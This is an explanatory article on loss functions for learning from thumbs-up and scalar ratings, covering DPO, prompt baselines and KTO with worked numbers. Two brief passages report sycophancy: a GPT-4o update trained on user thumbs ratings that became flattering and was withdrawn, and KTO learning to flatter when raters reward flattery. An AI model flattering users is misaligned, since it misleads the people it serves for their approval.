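# Training language models on binary and scalar feedback: the loss functions, and how feedback is divided into desirable and undesirable classes

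## What single-response feedback contains, and why it needs a baseline

Given a prompt, a language model makes some responses more likely than others. After the main training run, developers adjust these probabilities so that the model answers in ways people want, drawing much of their evidence from human judgements of the model's own responses. The best-known methods require a rater to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other. Other methods learn from judgements of single responses, which can be binary labels such as a thumbs-up or numbers such as four stars out of five. For both paired and single judgements, a loss function, the formula that training minimises, determines which way each judgement moves the model and how far.

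When a rater compares two responses, each is judged relative to the other. Feedback on a single response lacks this reference point, so the loss function has to supply a baseline.

### One prompt judged in three ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain, for a seven-year-old, why the sky is blue. Response A says that sunlight is a mix of colours and that air bounces the blue part around the most. Response B says that Rayleigh scattering is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. A rater who sees both can report that A is better than B. This is pairwise feedback, and the record contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. A rater who sees only A can give it a thumbs-up or a score, such as 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. The record then contains a prompt, a response and either a binary label or a scalar score. This feedback is unpaired because it doesn't require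 a second response to the same prompt.

These records differ in content as well as format. The comparison shows only that A ranks above B. A may be excellent and B passable, or both may be poor, and the record would be the same. With a thumbs-up, the rater approves of A by itself but doesn't indicate how good it is. The 4 does indicate how good A is, but on a scale whose units nobody has defined.

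A reward model is a network that predicts human judgements, so it can score any response without a person rating it. It can also turn one kind of feedback into another. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier, trained at Meta, that predicts whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would attach a heart emoji to a response. The training labels were binary, but the classifier outputs a probability, which works as a scalar score. For helpfulness and safety, the team used reward models trained on pairwise judgements by expert annotators.

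Users of deployed products mostly give binary feedback. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative-AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback. The usual format was a binary vote, most often thumbs up or down, often followed by a request for details. They also tried other designs on 13 eBay users. A five-star scale seemed unclear in scope and too finely graded; one participant complained of "too many shades of gray". The sample of products leans towards large, free, English-language services, and six of the 32 were from eBay, which took part in the study, but it includes ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search.

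Deployed systems gather fewer comparisons than single ratings largely because comparisons take more work. The product has to generate two responses, and the user has to read both. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* that pairwise data generally comes from paid raters, whereas users can produce single ratings at a much larger scale. They add that two strong responses become harder to tell apart as models improve. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, likewise describe binary data as cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant. Deployed systems do gather some comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists both side-by-side preferences and thumbs ratings among the metrics the company checks when it tries a new model on a small number of users.

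Single-response feedback is abundant only because chatbots handle so many messages, and users rate a tiny share of them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Google's programming assistant, Cider Chat, over nine weeks and about 36,000 conversation turns. They clicked a thumb on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. At Meta, Han and colleagues report, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. The people who click are also not a random sample. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs data from Anthropic's model Claude, cautions that these users select themselves and may click mostly when a response was notably helpful or notably bad.

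Companies still train on this feedback. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It concluded that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably made the sycophancy worse.

### The objective and its ideal policy

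Most of these losses share a goal, which helps show what a single label or score should do to a model. To state it, let x be a prompt and y a response. The policy, π, is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. It answers x with y with probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive token of y. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts, usually one already fine-tuned on example answers. The reward R(x,y) is a number for how good the response is. Labels, scores and comparisons are all evidence about R.

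Training should raise the reward without carrying the policy far from the reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities (natural logs throughout). It equals zero when the two distributions match and is positive otherwise. The objective, for each prompt, is

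maximise over π: E_{y∼π}[R(x,y)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where E denotes an average and the positive number β sets the strength of regularisation. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy without the penalty can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

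If π may be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution, and the derivation takes four steps.

1. Write the KL term as an average. The objective becomes the average under π of R(x,y) − β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].
2. Divide by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − R(x,y)/β.
3. Fold the reward into the denominator of the log. The reference probability then appears as π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β). These weights do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, Z(x), and call the resulting distribution π*. The quantity to minimise is now KL(π || π*) − log Z(x).
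4. Z(x) does not depend on π, so only the KL divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*.

The ideal policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

with

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β)

The ideal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(R/β), which grows with the reward R, then divides by Z(x) so that they sum to 1. Z(x), called the partition function, is the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's responses to that prompt. This result is older than language-model training and is still used. For example, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) starts from it to work out exactly how much reward a policy can gain under the penalty.

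Z(x) is almost impossible to compute exactly because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses that are 100 tokens long. Sampling from the reference model gives an estimate, but every sample needs a score, and a log of user feedback typically holds only one response to each prompt.

### How a comparison removes Z(x)

Taking logs of the ideal policy and rearranging gives an expression for the reward:

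R(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of the ideal policy. Any policy's implicit reward for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference model's. It is zero for every response at the start of training, then becomes positive for responses that training makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely.

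Pairwise methods add an assumption about how raters choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and if y₁'s reward is one unit higher, it is about 0.73. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same β log Z(x) term, which cancels in the difference.

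Rafailov and colleagues built Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, on this cancellation. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the DPO loss on one comparison is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Computing the DPO loss only requires running two models, the policy and a reference model, on two known responses. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is higher by 1, the loss has fallen to about 0.31. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. Before DPO, developers usually fitted a separate reward model and then trained the policy against it with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.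 In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. DPO was also much simpler to run, and it became the standard loss for pairwise feedback.

The same paper proves that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they have the same ideal policy and give the same choice probabilities for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model. For example, one function might give every response to one question three more points than the other function does, and score responses to another question identically. Comparisons therefore carry no information about the overall level of reward on a prompt, and the ideal policy does not depend on that level.

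### What remains with only one response

Take away y_l and the subtraction goes with it. The reward of the one remaining response equals its implicit reward plus β log Z(x), and a label or score gives at best the total. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, draw out the consequence. Their experiments are on image and video generators, but the algebra is the same for text. Move β log Z(x) to the other side of the equation, and the sign of the implicit reward gives a decision rule:

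π*(y|x) > π_ref(y|x) exactly when R(x,y) > β log Z(x)

The ideal policy makes a response more likely than the reference model does if the response's reward exceeds the prompt baseline, β log Z(x), and less likely if the reward is below it. Whether a response's probability should rise or fall therefore depends on how its reward compares with those of the other responses the reference model might give to the same prompt, not on whether the response is good in an absolute sense.

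The baseline, β log Z(x), always lies between the reference model's average reward on the prompt and the highest reward among the responses it can produce. It is near the average when β is large and near the highest reward when β is small. It is also the highest value of the objective that any policy can attain on the prompt, because the objective equals β log Z(x) when the KL divergence in step 4 of the derivation is zero. The optimal policy therefore raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds the best attainable trade-off between reward and drift from the reference model.

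One workaround is to build pairs from single ratings. This works if a dataset has several scored responses to the same prompt, although Bai and colleagues object that it discards the absolute scale of the scores and can amplify noise when the scores are close. If each prompt has only one response, every pair must join responses to different prompts. The difference between the two rewards then equals the difference between the implicit rewards plus β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂). These last two terms don't cancel, and they reflect how easy the two prompts are.

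### When the reward is really 0 or 1

Binary labels avoid part of this difficulty. Suppose that R = 1 for a right response and R = 0 for a wrong one, and that the labels are always correct. If β = 1 and a fraction p of the reference model's responses to a prompt are right, the average of exp(R) is Z(x) = (1 − p) + p·e, where e ≈ 2.718, and the prompt baseline is log Z(x). Z(x) is about 2.55 and the baseline about 0.93 when p = 0.9, compared with about 1.17 and 0.16 when p = 0.1.

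| Reference model's success rate | Prompt baseline | Ideal change in a right response's probability | Ideal change in a wrong response's probability | Ideal policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | × 2.32 | × 0.85 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.62 | × 1.46 | × 0.54 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.93 | × 1.07 | × 0.39 | 96% |

The baseline varies widely between these prompts, but it stays between 0 and 1. A right response has reward 1, above the baseline, and a wrong response has reward 0, below it, so the label gives the correct direction of change for any prompt and any value of β. (If the reference model is always right or always wrong on a prompt, the baseline equals the only possible reward and the ideal change is zero.) Someone with these labels can therefore sort responses into a desirable class, whose probability the loss raises, and an undesirable class, whose probability it lowers, without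 knowing Z(x) for any prompt.

The size of the change should depend on how unexpected the outcome is. A thumbs-up should more than double the response's probability on the hard prompt but raise it by only 7% on the easy one. A thumbs-down should reduce a wrong answer's probability by about 15% on the hard prompt and about 61% on the easy one. The label looks the same on either prompt, so a loss that treats every thumbs-up alike will change the probability too much on some prompts or too little on others.

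DPO would avoid this problem on the same data because its loss uses only the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses. The ideal implicit rewards for a right and a wrong response are 0.84 and −0.16 on the hard prompt, and 0.07 and −0.93 on the easy prompt, so the difference is 1 in both cases.

A smaller β makes the corrections larger but still unequal. At β = 0.1, the baselines are about 0.77 for the hard prompt and 0.99 for the easy one, and the ideal policy is right almost every time on both. A right response must therefore become ten times as likely on the hard prompt and about 1.1 times as likely on the easy one.

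The guarantee about direction also depends on the label being the true reward. A user's vote is often closer to a random sample, because different people would vote differently on the same response. The natural reward is then the probability of a thumbs-up, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so these binary labels behave much like scores. For example, if the reference model gives two answers to a prompt equally often, and 90% of users would approve of the first and 70% of the second, the baseline with β = 1 is about 0.80. The ideal policy should make the second answer somewhat less likely than the reference model does, even though most votes on it are thumbs-up.

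### Why a score does not settle the direction

With a scalar score, it becomes uncertain whether a response counts as desirable or undesirable, because the same score can require opposite updates on different prompts. For example, the reward might be a rating from 1 to 5, with β = 1. If half of the reference model's responses to an easy prompt earn a 4 and half a 5, the baseline is about 4.62. The ideal policy then lowers the probability of a response rated 4 to roughly half its value under the reference model. If half of the responses to a harder prompt earn a 2 and half a 4, the baseline is about 3.43, and the ideal policy raises the probability of a response rated 4 by about three quarters.

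No single threshold for the whole dataset works for both prompts. Counting a 4 as desirable pushes the model in the wrong direction on the easy prompt, and counting it as undesirable does the same on the hard one. In general, a single threshold tends to reward mediocre answers to easy prompts and punish the best answers the model can find to hard ones.

Differences in raters' strictness have a similar effect. If the person who rated one prompt scores every response a point lower than other raters would, the rewards on that prompt and its baseline all fall by one. The ideal policy doesn't change, for the same reason that prompt-level shifts are harmless in comparisons. But with a fixed dividing line, some responses that would have been classed as desirable are now classed as undesirable.

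To keep their method easy to run, Bai and colleagues accept the error that comes from replacing the prompt baseline with one number for the whole dataset, usually the median score. They assume that scores rise and fall with the true reward, and they give more weight to responses whose scores lie far from that number. The method loses more accuracy the more the baseline varies from prompt to prompt, so it loses little if all prompts are about equally hard for the reference model. Richemond and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate the baseline for each prompt.

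### Prompt baseline, score cutoff and reference point

Losses for unpaired feedback involve three different quantities that each look like the boundary between good and bad responses, and papers do not always distinguish them.

| Quantity | What it is compared with | How widely one value applies | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt baseline, β log Z(x) | The true reward of a response | One prompt | The reward function, the reference model and β |
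| Score cutoff | The score in the dataset | Usually the whole dataset | Whoever prepares the data |
| Reference point | The implicit reward of the policy | Depends on the loss, often a batch | The design of the loss |

The prompt baseline is a property of the problem and doesn't depend on whether anyone estimates it or on any decision about the data. The score cutoff is the score used to split a dataset into desirable and undesirable examples before training. Moving it from 3 to 4 changes which responses the loss makes more likely and which it makes less likely. The reference point is the value of the implicit reward that the loss treats as neutral during training. Moving it changes how strongly the loss pushes on each response, but every response stays in its class.

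The loss of Bai and colleagues uses both a cutoff and a reference point. The cutoff is the median score, which decides whether an image counts as desirable. The reference point is zero, because the loss passes the implicit reward to a logistic function without subtracting anything. Zero is a natural choice because, under the ideal policy, a response whose reward equals the prompt baseline has an implicit reward of zero. But if the median puts a response in the wrong class, the loss moves its implicit reward in the wrong direction, whatever the reference point.

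The papers' symbols conflict. Bai and colleagues write τ for the score cutoff and τ*(x) for the prompt baseline. Richemond and colleagues use τ for the regularisation strength β and V*(x) for the baseline, which they call a value function. KTO, a loss modelled on how people value gains and losses, has a reference point z0. Ethayarajh and colleagues define z0 as a KL divergence and multiply it by β only afterwards. They estimate z0 from the policy during training and use one value for all the examples in a small batch, even when the prompts differ.

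## KTO, a loss modelled on how people value gains and losses

KTO learns from responses that are each labelled only as desirable or undesirable. Because there is no second response to compare with, Ethayarajh and colleagues borrowed the idea from behavioural economics that people judge an outcome by how far it lies above or below some reference point. In KTO the outcome is the implicit reward of a response. Training is meant to move the rewards of desirable responses above the reference point and those of undesirable ones below it.

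### The value function from prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and extended it in 1992. The theory explains why people turn down gambles that would pay off on average. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) gives the example of a gamble that wins $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 with 20% probability. The gamble returns $60 on average, but most people would take a much smaller sure payment instead.

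The core of the theory is a value function, which converts an outcome z into the value a person places on it:

v(z) = (z − z0)^α if z ≥ z0

v(z) = −λ (z0 − z)^α if z < z0

Here z0 is the reference point, often what the person already has. When the exponent α is below 1, each extra dollar matters less the further the outcome is from z0, an effect called diminishing sensitivity. When the factor λ is above 1, a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman asked volunteers what sure amount they would accept in place of various gambles, and found median values of 0.88 for α and 2.25 for λ. With α at 0.88, doubling a gain multiplies its value by only about 1.84.

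With these medians and z0 = 0, winning $100 has a value of 57.5 and losing $100 has a value of −129.5. The gamble above then has a value of 0.8 × 57.5 − 0.2 × 129.5, or about 20, which is also the value of a sure $30. A typical person would therefore accept $30 to give up a gamble that pays $60 on average.

Prospect theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by overestimating the chance of rare events. KTO leaves it out, on the grounds that nobody sees the full range of responses a language model might give.

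Ethayarajh and colleagues also replaced the value function's curve with the logistic function σ, because the original's exponent makes training numerically unstable. The original curve's slope for a gain is 0.88 (z − z0)^(−0.12), which grows without limit as z approaches z0, and every response has an implicit reward of exactly zero when training starts. The logistic function keeps the general shape, since sensitivity still falls on both sides of the reference point, but its slope never exceeds 1/4.

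The original curve keeps rising, so a larger gain is always worth noticeably more, whereas the logistic curve becomes almost flat for large gains. The logistic curve is also symmetric, so it contains no loss aversion. KTO uses the class weights λ_D and λ_U for this instead, but they depend on an example's label, not on whether its implicit reward is currently above or below the reference point. Both weights are 1 by default, so standard KTO isn't loss-averse.

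### The full loss

Write h(x,y) for the implicit reward, β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The reference point comes from the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model:

z0 = KL(π || π_ref)

The value of a labelled response is

v(x,y) = λ_D σ(h(x,y) − βz0) if y is desirable

v(x,y) = λ_U σ(βz0 − h(x,y)) if y is undesirable

and the KTO loss is the average of λ_y − v(x,y) over the dataset, where λ_y is the weight of the example's class. Subtracting v from λ_y only keeps the loss from going negative.

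The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the policy's own responses, so βz0 is the policy's average implicit reward on the prompt. For the ideal policy, the implicit reward is the true reward minus the prompt baseline, so a response is at KTO's reference point when its reward equals the average reward of the policy's responses. DPO instead compares the preferred response with the rejected one.

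Ethayarajh and colleagues chose this reference point to discourage crude improvements. If the policy makes a desirable response more likely by shifting towards confident, bulleted answers in general, the average implicit reward also rises, so the response's reward increases little relative to the average. To reduce the loss, the policy has to learn what makes that particular response good.

A case with two possible outputs shows how strong the effect can be. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives KTO for a binary classifier whose reference model gives each output a probability of one half. If the policy gives the desirable output probability p, then with β = 1 its distance above the reference point is

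h − z0 = (1 − p) log [p/(1 − p)]

At p = 0.9, the desirable output has an implicit reward of 0.59 but is only 0.22 above the reference point, while the undesirable output is 1.98 below it. The desirable output is never more than 0.28 above the reference point, whatever the value of p. With an exact reference point, a desirable response that dominates the policy's output therefore stays close to neutral, while undesirable responses move quickly into the flat part of the curve.

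### One training step

Computing z0 exactly would mean sampling many responses from the policy at every step, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from the examples it is already processing. The following example uses a batch of four, with β = 0.1 and both class weights equal to 1.

1. Run the policy and the reference model on each labelled response, and multiply the log ratio by β to get the implicit reward.
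2. Pair each prompt with the next example's response, giving (x₁,y₂), (x₂,y₃), (x₃,y₄) and (x₄,y₁), and run both models on these mismatched pairs. Suppose the log ratios are 6, −1, 4 and 3. Their average is 3.
3. If the average is negative, replace it with zero. Here it is positive, so z0 = 3 and the reference point on the scale of the implicit reward is βz0 = 0.3.
4. Compute the loss for each labelled response.
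5. Update the policy, treating z0 as a constant.

| Example | Label | Log ratio | Implicit reward | Distance from reference point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desirable | 12 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 2 | Desirable | −2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Undesirable | −15 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| 4 | Undesirable | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

The average loss is 0.40, down from 0.50 at the start of training, when every distance is zero. Examples 2 and 4 are on the wrong side of the reference point and have the largest losses.

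The mismatched pairs are strange text, such as a recipe offered as the answer to a question about tax law. Ethayarajh and colleagues use them because the matched responses are often in the dataset for being very good or very bad, so their implicit rewards are too extreme to represent the average. The resulting estimate is biased. A true KL divergence is never negative, but this average can be, because the responses don't come from the policy. Setting negative values to zero biases the estimate upwards but reduces its variance. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that a human's reference point would also be biased, since people give too much weight to whatever they have rated recently. This is an analogy, and the stronger argument for the estimate is that it takes little compute.

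The objective in the previous section subtracts a KL penalty, whose gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference model. In KTO, z0 exerts no such pull, because no gradient passes through it (step 5). A rise in z0 only changes where each example sits on the logistic curve, and therefore how strongly the next update raises or lowers that example's probability.

The estimate also depends on how many examples the hardware processes together. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, recommends at least four. A trainer can add up gradients from many small groups before each update, but each group still gets its own z0, which will be poor if the group is tiny. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest skipping the estimate and setting z0 = 0 if the reference model has already been through supervised fine-tuning on the same desirable responses. In that case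 the estimate soon falls close to zero, so skipping it saves computation.

### Why very easy and very hard examples have little effect

Let u = h(x,y) − βz0 be the distance from the reference point. For a desirable example the loss is λ_D (1 − σ(u)). The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), and because the reference model and z0 are constants, the gradient of u is β ∇log π(y|x). The gradient of the loss is therefore

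−λ_D β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) ∇log π(y|x)

For an undesirable example the loss is λ_U (1 − σ(−u)), which equals λ_U σ(u), and the gradient is

+λ_U β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) ∇log π(y|x)

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones. The label determines the direction of each update, which is scaled by σ(u)(1 − σ(u)). This factor peaks at 0.25 when u = 0 and shrinks towards zero as u moves away from 0. For comparison, the table gives the factor for a desirable example under −log σ(u), the curve that DPO uses.

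| Distance u of a desirable example | KTO factor | Factor with −log σ(u) |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

With both curves, the policy nearly stops updating on examples it already gets right. On examples it gets badly wrong, DPO's curve gives the largest updates and KTO's gives almost none. Values as low as u = −6 can occur in practice. With β = 0.1, this means a log ratio 60 below z0. Over a 300-token response, that is an average of 0.2 per token, or each token about 18% less likely.

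KTO also needs a higher learning rate than DPO because its factors are smaller. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times DPO's usual setting. Hugging Face advises staying at or below 10⁻⁶ for most models when β = 0.1.

Whether it helps to ignore hard examples depends on why they are hard. If a user accidentally clicks thumbs-up on a rude reply, and hundreds of correct labels have already taught the policy to avoid rudeness, that reply will have a very negative implicit reward. Under KTO the wrong label then has almost no effect, whereas a loss with DPO's curve would give it close to the maximum weight. But KTO can discount a wrong label only after the policy has learned the opposite from other examples. At the start of training every example has u = 0, so a wrong label counts as much as a correct one. KTO also doesn't correct for errors that follow a pattern. If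 most raters reward flattery, the policy learns to flatter, and the few labels that penalise flattery become the hard examples, which KTO gives little weight.

The same mechanism causes underfitting when a hard example is correct. A rare but valid exception, such as a blunt refusal that users rightly approve of, looks just like a mislabelled reply. To counter this, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest lowering β and training for more epochs (passes through the data). Suppose a desirable response has a log ratio 40 below z0. At β = 0.1, u is −4 and the full multiplier, β σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), is 0.0018. At β = 0.02, u is −0.8 and the multiplier is 0.0043, more than twice as large despite the smaller β. But lowering β also increases the influence of mislabelled examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for pairwise data with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when there is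 a lot of either.

### What each part contributes

To see which parts of the loss matter, Ethayarajh and colleagues changed them one at a time. They trained Zephyr-SFT, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, for one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. They tested the resulting models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Both scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

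| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond supervised fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z0 = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a concave value function, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with the identity as value function | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with no reference model (λ_D = 1.75) | 47.5 | 51.6 |

The shape of the curve matters most. Replacing σ with log σ restores DPO's large gradients on badly wrong examples, and it removes most of KTO's gain on GSM8K and all of it on BBH. This is the best evidence that ignoring hard examples helped on this dataset. With the identity function, the value of a response is its distance from the reference point, so the gradient doesn't shrink as that distance grows. The policy can keep reducing the loss by lowering an undesirable response's log-probability without limit, which probably explains the collapse on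 BBH.

The reference point matters less. Removing it lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. All the GSM8K scores in this experiment are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the test had about 200 questions, and a 4-point difference on a test that small could be due to chance. The version without a reference model assumes that such a model would give every response the same probability. It saves memory and scores only 1 point lower on BBH, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found it more sensitive to the class weights.

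Results on other benchmarks are less clear. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 57 and 59 for every version. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, standard KTO scored 31.2, below both the starting model (36.3) and the concave version (36.6). All of these results come from one base model and one dataset.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues make a broader claim than that KTO works. They argue that successful alignment losses in general resemble human valuation, and that this partly explains their success. They call such losses human-aware losses, or HALOs. A loss belongs to the family if, apart from a constant, it is an average of terms of the form

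± v( r(x,y) − E_Q[r(x,y′)] )

where r is the log ratio multiplied by a positive factor, Q is a distribution over responses that supplies the reference point, and v is a function that never decreases and is concave for gains. The definition doesn't require loss aversion. DPO qualifies, with v = log σ and with all of Q's probability on the rejected response. So does PPO's clipped loss.

They tested the claim by comparing two HALOs with two other methods. The HALOs were DPO and a version of PPO that trained on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. The other methods were SLiC, a pairwise loss that enforces a margin between two responses, and conditional fine-tuning, which marks good and bad training responses with different control tokens. They applied all four to seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, and used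 GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with those used for supervised fine-tuning. The HALOs did at least as well as the other methods at every size, but the difference was statistically significant only from about 13 billion parameters. Only the HALO-trained Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters matched the responses used for supervised fine-tuning.

These results are consistent with the claim, but they don't isolate the effect of belonging to the family, because the four methods also differ in many other ways. SLiC and conditional fine-tuning, for example, don't measure log ratios against a reference model. The KTO paper says that the question is hard to answer because both groups are so diverse.

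In the KTO paper's ablations, being a human-aware loss (HALO) doesn't predict which version of KTO does well. KTO without z0 is not a HALO, yet it scored 49.5 on GSM8K and 49.0 on BBH, while the concave version is a HALO and scored 42.5 and 43.2. The version with the identity function is also a HALO, since a straight line counts as concave, and it produced the worst result. Whether the curve saturates on hard examples is a better predictor. The KTO paper also acknowledges that the value function for money almost certainly differs from the way people judge text.

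A rival account does without psychology. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) builds on a result by Haldar and colleagues from 2025, who showed that many preference losses estimate a divergence, a measure of how far apart the distributions of good and bad responses are. Training then amounts to finding whatever best separates the two. KTO fits this description. With a fixed z0, classes of equal size and weights of 1, its loss is

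½ [1 − (average σ(u) on desirable examples − average σ(u) on undesirable examples)]

The largest possible difference between the two averages, over all functions with values between 0 and 1, is called the total variation distance. The function that reaches it equals 1 wherever a response is more common among the desirable examples and 0 wherever it is more common among the undesirable ones, regardless of how much more common it is.

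### Contradictory judgements of the same responses

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theorem based on this all-or-nothing behaviour as a reason for KTO's success on noisy data. Suppose raters compare responses a and b to one prompt, and 60% prefer a. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.01 to a and 0.9 to b, and β = 0.1.

Let m be the implicit reward of a minus that of b. DPO's average loss is

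−0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m)

Its derivative is σ(m) − 0.6, so the minimum is at σ(m) = 0.6, or m = log(0.6/0.4). Substituting the definition of the implicit reward gives

π(a|x)/π(b|x) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β) × π_ref(a|x)/π_ref(b|x) = 1.5¹⁰ × 0.01/0.9 ≈ 57.7/90 ≈ 0.64

DPO's optimal policy raises response a's share of the two responses' combined probability from about 1% to 39%. Response b, which most raters rejected, still has the other 61%.

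For KTO, each comparison becomes one desirable and one undesirable example, so a carries a desirable label 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. With equal class weights of 1, the loss summed over the two responses is

0.6 (1 − σ(u_a)) + 0.4 σ(u_a) + 0.4 (1 − σ(u_b)) + 0.6 σ(u_b) = 1 − 0.2 σ(u_a) + 0.2 σ(u_b)

This always falls as a's implicit reward rises and as b's drops, so there is no balance point, and the optimal policy gives a all the probability. A majority of 51% would lead to the same result, whatever β and the reference model are.

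Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as better worst-case behaviour, and it is when the reference model is badly wrong. If thousands of people have voted and the model's preference for b comes from pretraining on web text, there is little reason to let it outweigh their votes. But DPO is working correctly here, because 0.64 is exactly the ratio that the regularised objective prescribes for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who trusts the votes more can choose a smaller β. At β = 0.05, the ratio is about 37, and a receives 97% of the shared probability.

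The disagreement is about whether the reference model's probabilities count as evidence. If the 60% comes from ten raters, it is weak evidence, since an evenly divided population would give output *a* at least six of the ten votes 38% of the time. The reference model's ninety-fold preference for *b* might then reflect a real difference, such as a factual error in *a*. An optimum that ignores that preference gives up the protection that regularisation was meant to provide. It also disregards the minority's preference, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that always siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness and could make models' behaviour more uniform. For these reasons, the theorem is better read as describing a choice than as showing that KTO is more robust.

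Training usually stops well short of the optimum. When the labels split 60–40, the upward and downward pushes on output *a* mostly cancel, leaving a net push one-fifth as strong as unanimous labels would give. That push weakens as the implicit rewards move away from the reference point. The starting model, β and the number of epochs therefore influence the trained policy, even though two of them drop out of the theorem.

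The theorem also conflicts with *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024), which argues that with both class weights at 1, KTO has the same optimal policy as the regularised objective and DPO. The example above is a counterexample, because the regularised optimum leaves b with 61% of the shared probability and KTO's leaves it with none.

### One reference point for many prompts

Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the partition function Z(x) is the same for every prompt in a batch. KTO never computes Z(x), but it compares all the implicit rewards in a batch with one number, so it doesn't adjust for how the baseline varies between prompts.

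A wrong reference point changes only the size of each example's gradient in KTO, and how much that matters depends on β. Suppose a batch contains two prompts with true KL divergences of 2 and 10, and the shared estimate is 6. A response that sits exactly at its own prompt's true reference point is then 4 away from the estimate. With β = 0.1, this error scales to 0.4, and the gradient factor falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. With β = 0.5, it scales to 2, and the factor falls to 0.105, less than half of what it should be.

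Estimating the KL divergence separately for each prompt would only partly answer the objection. The prompt baseline equals the ideal policy's average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, and z0 reflects only the KL term. KTO therefore doesn't directly account for how good the responses to a prompt usually are, so it can't reproduce the larger corrections that right answers to hard prompts need. At the start of training, right answers to hard and easy prompts receive the same gradient factor.

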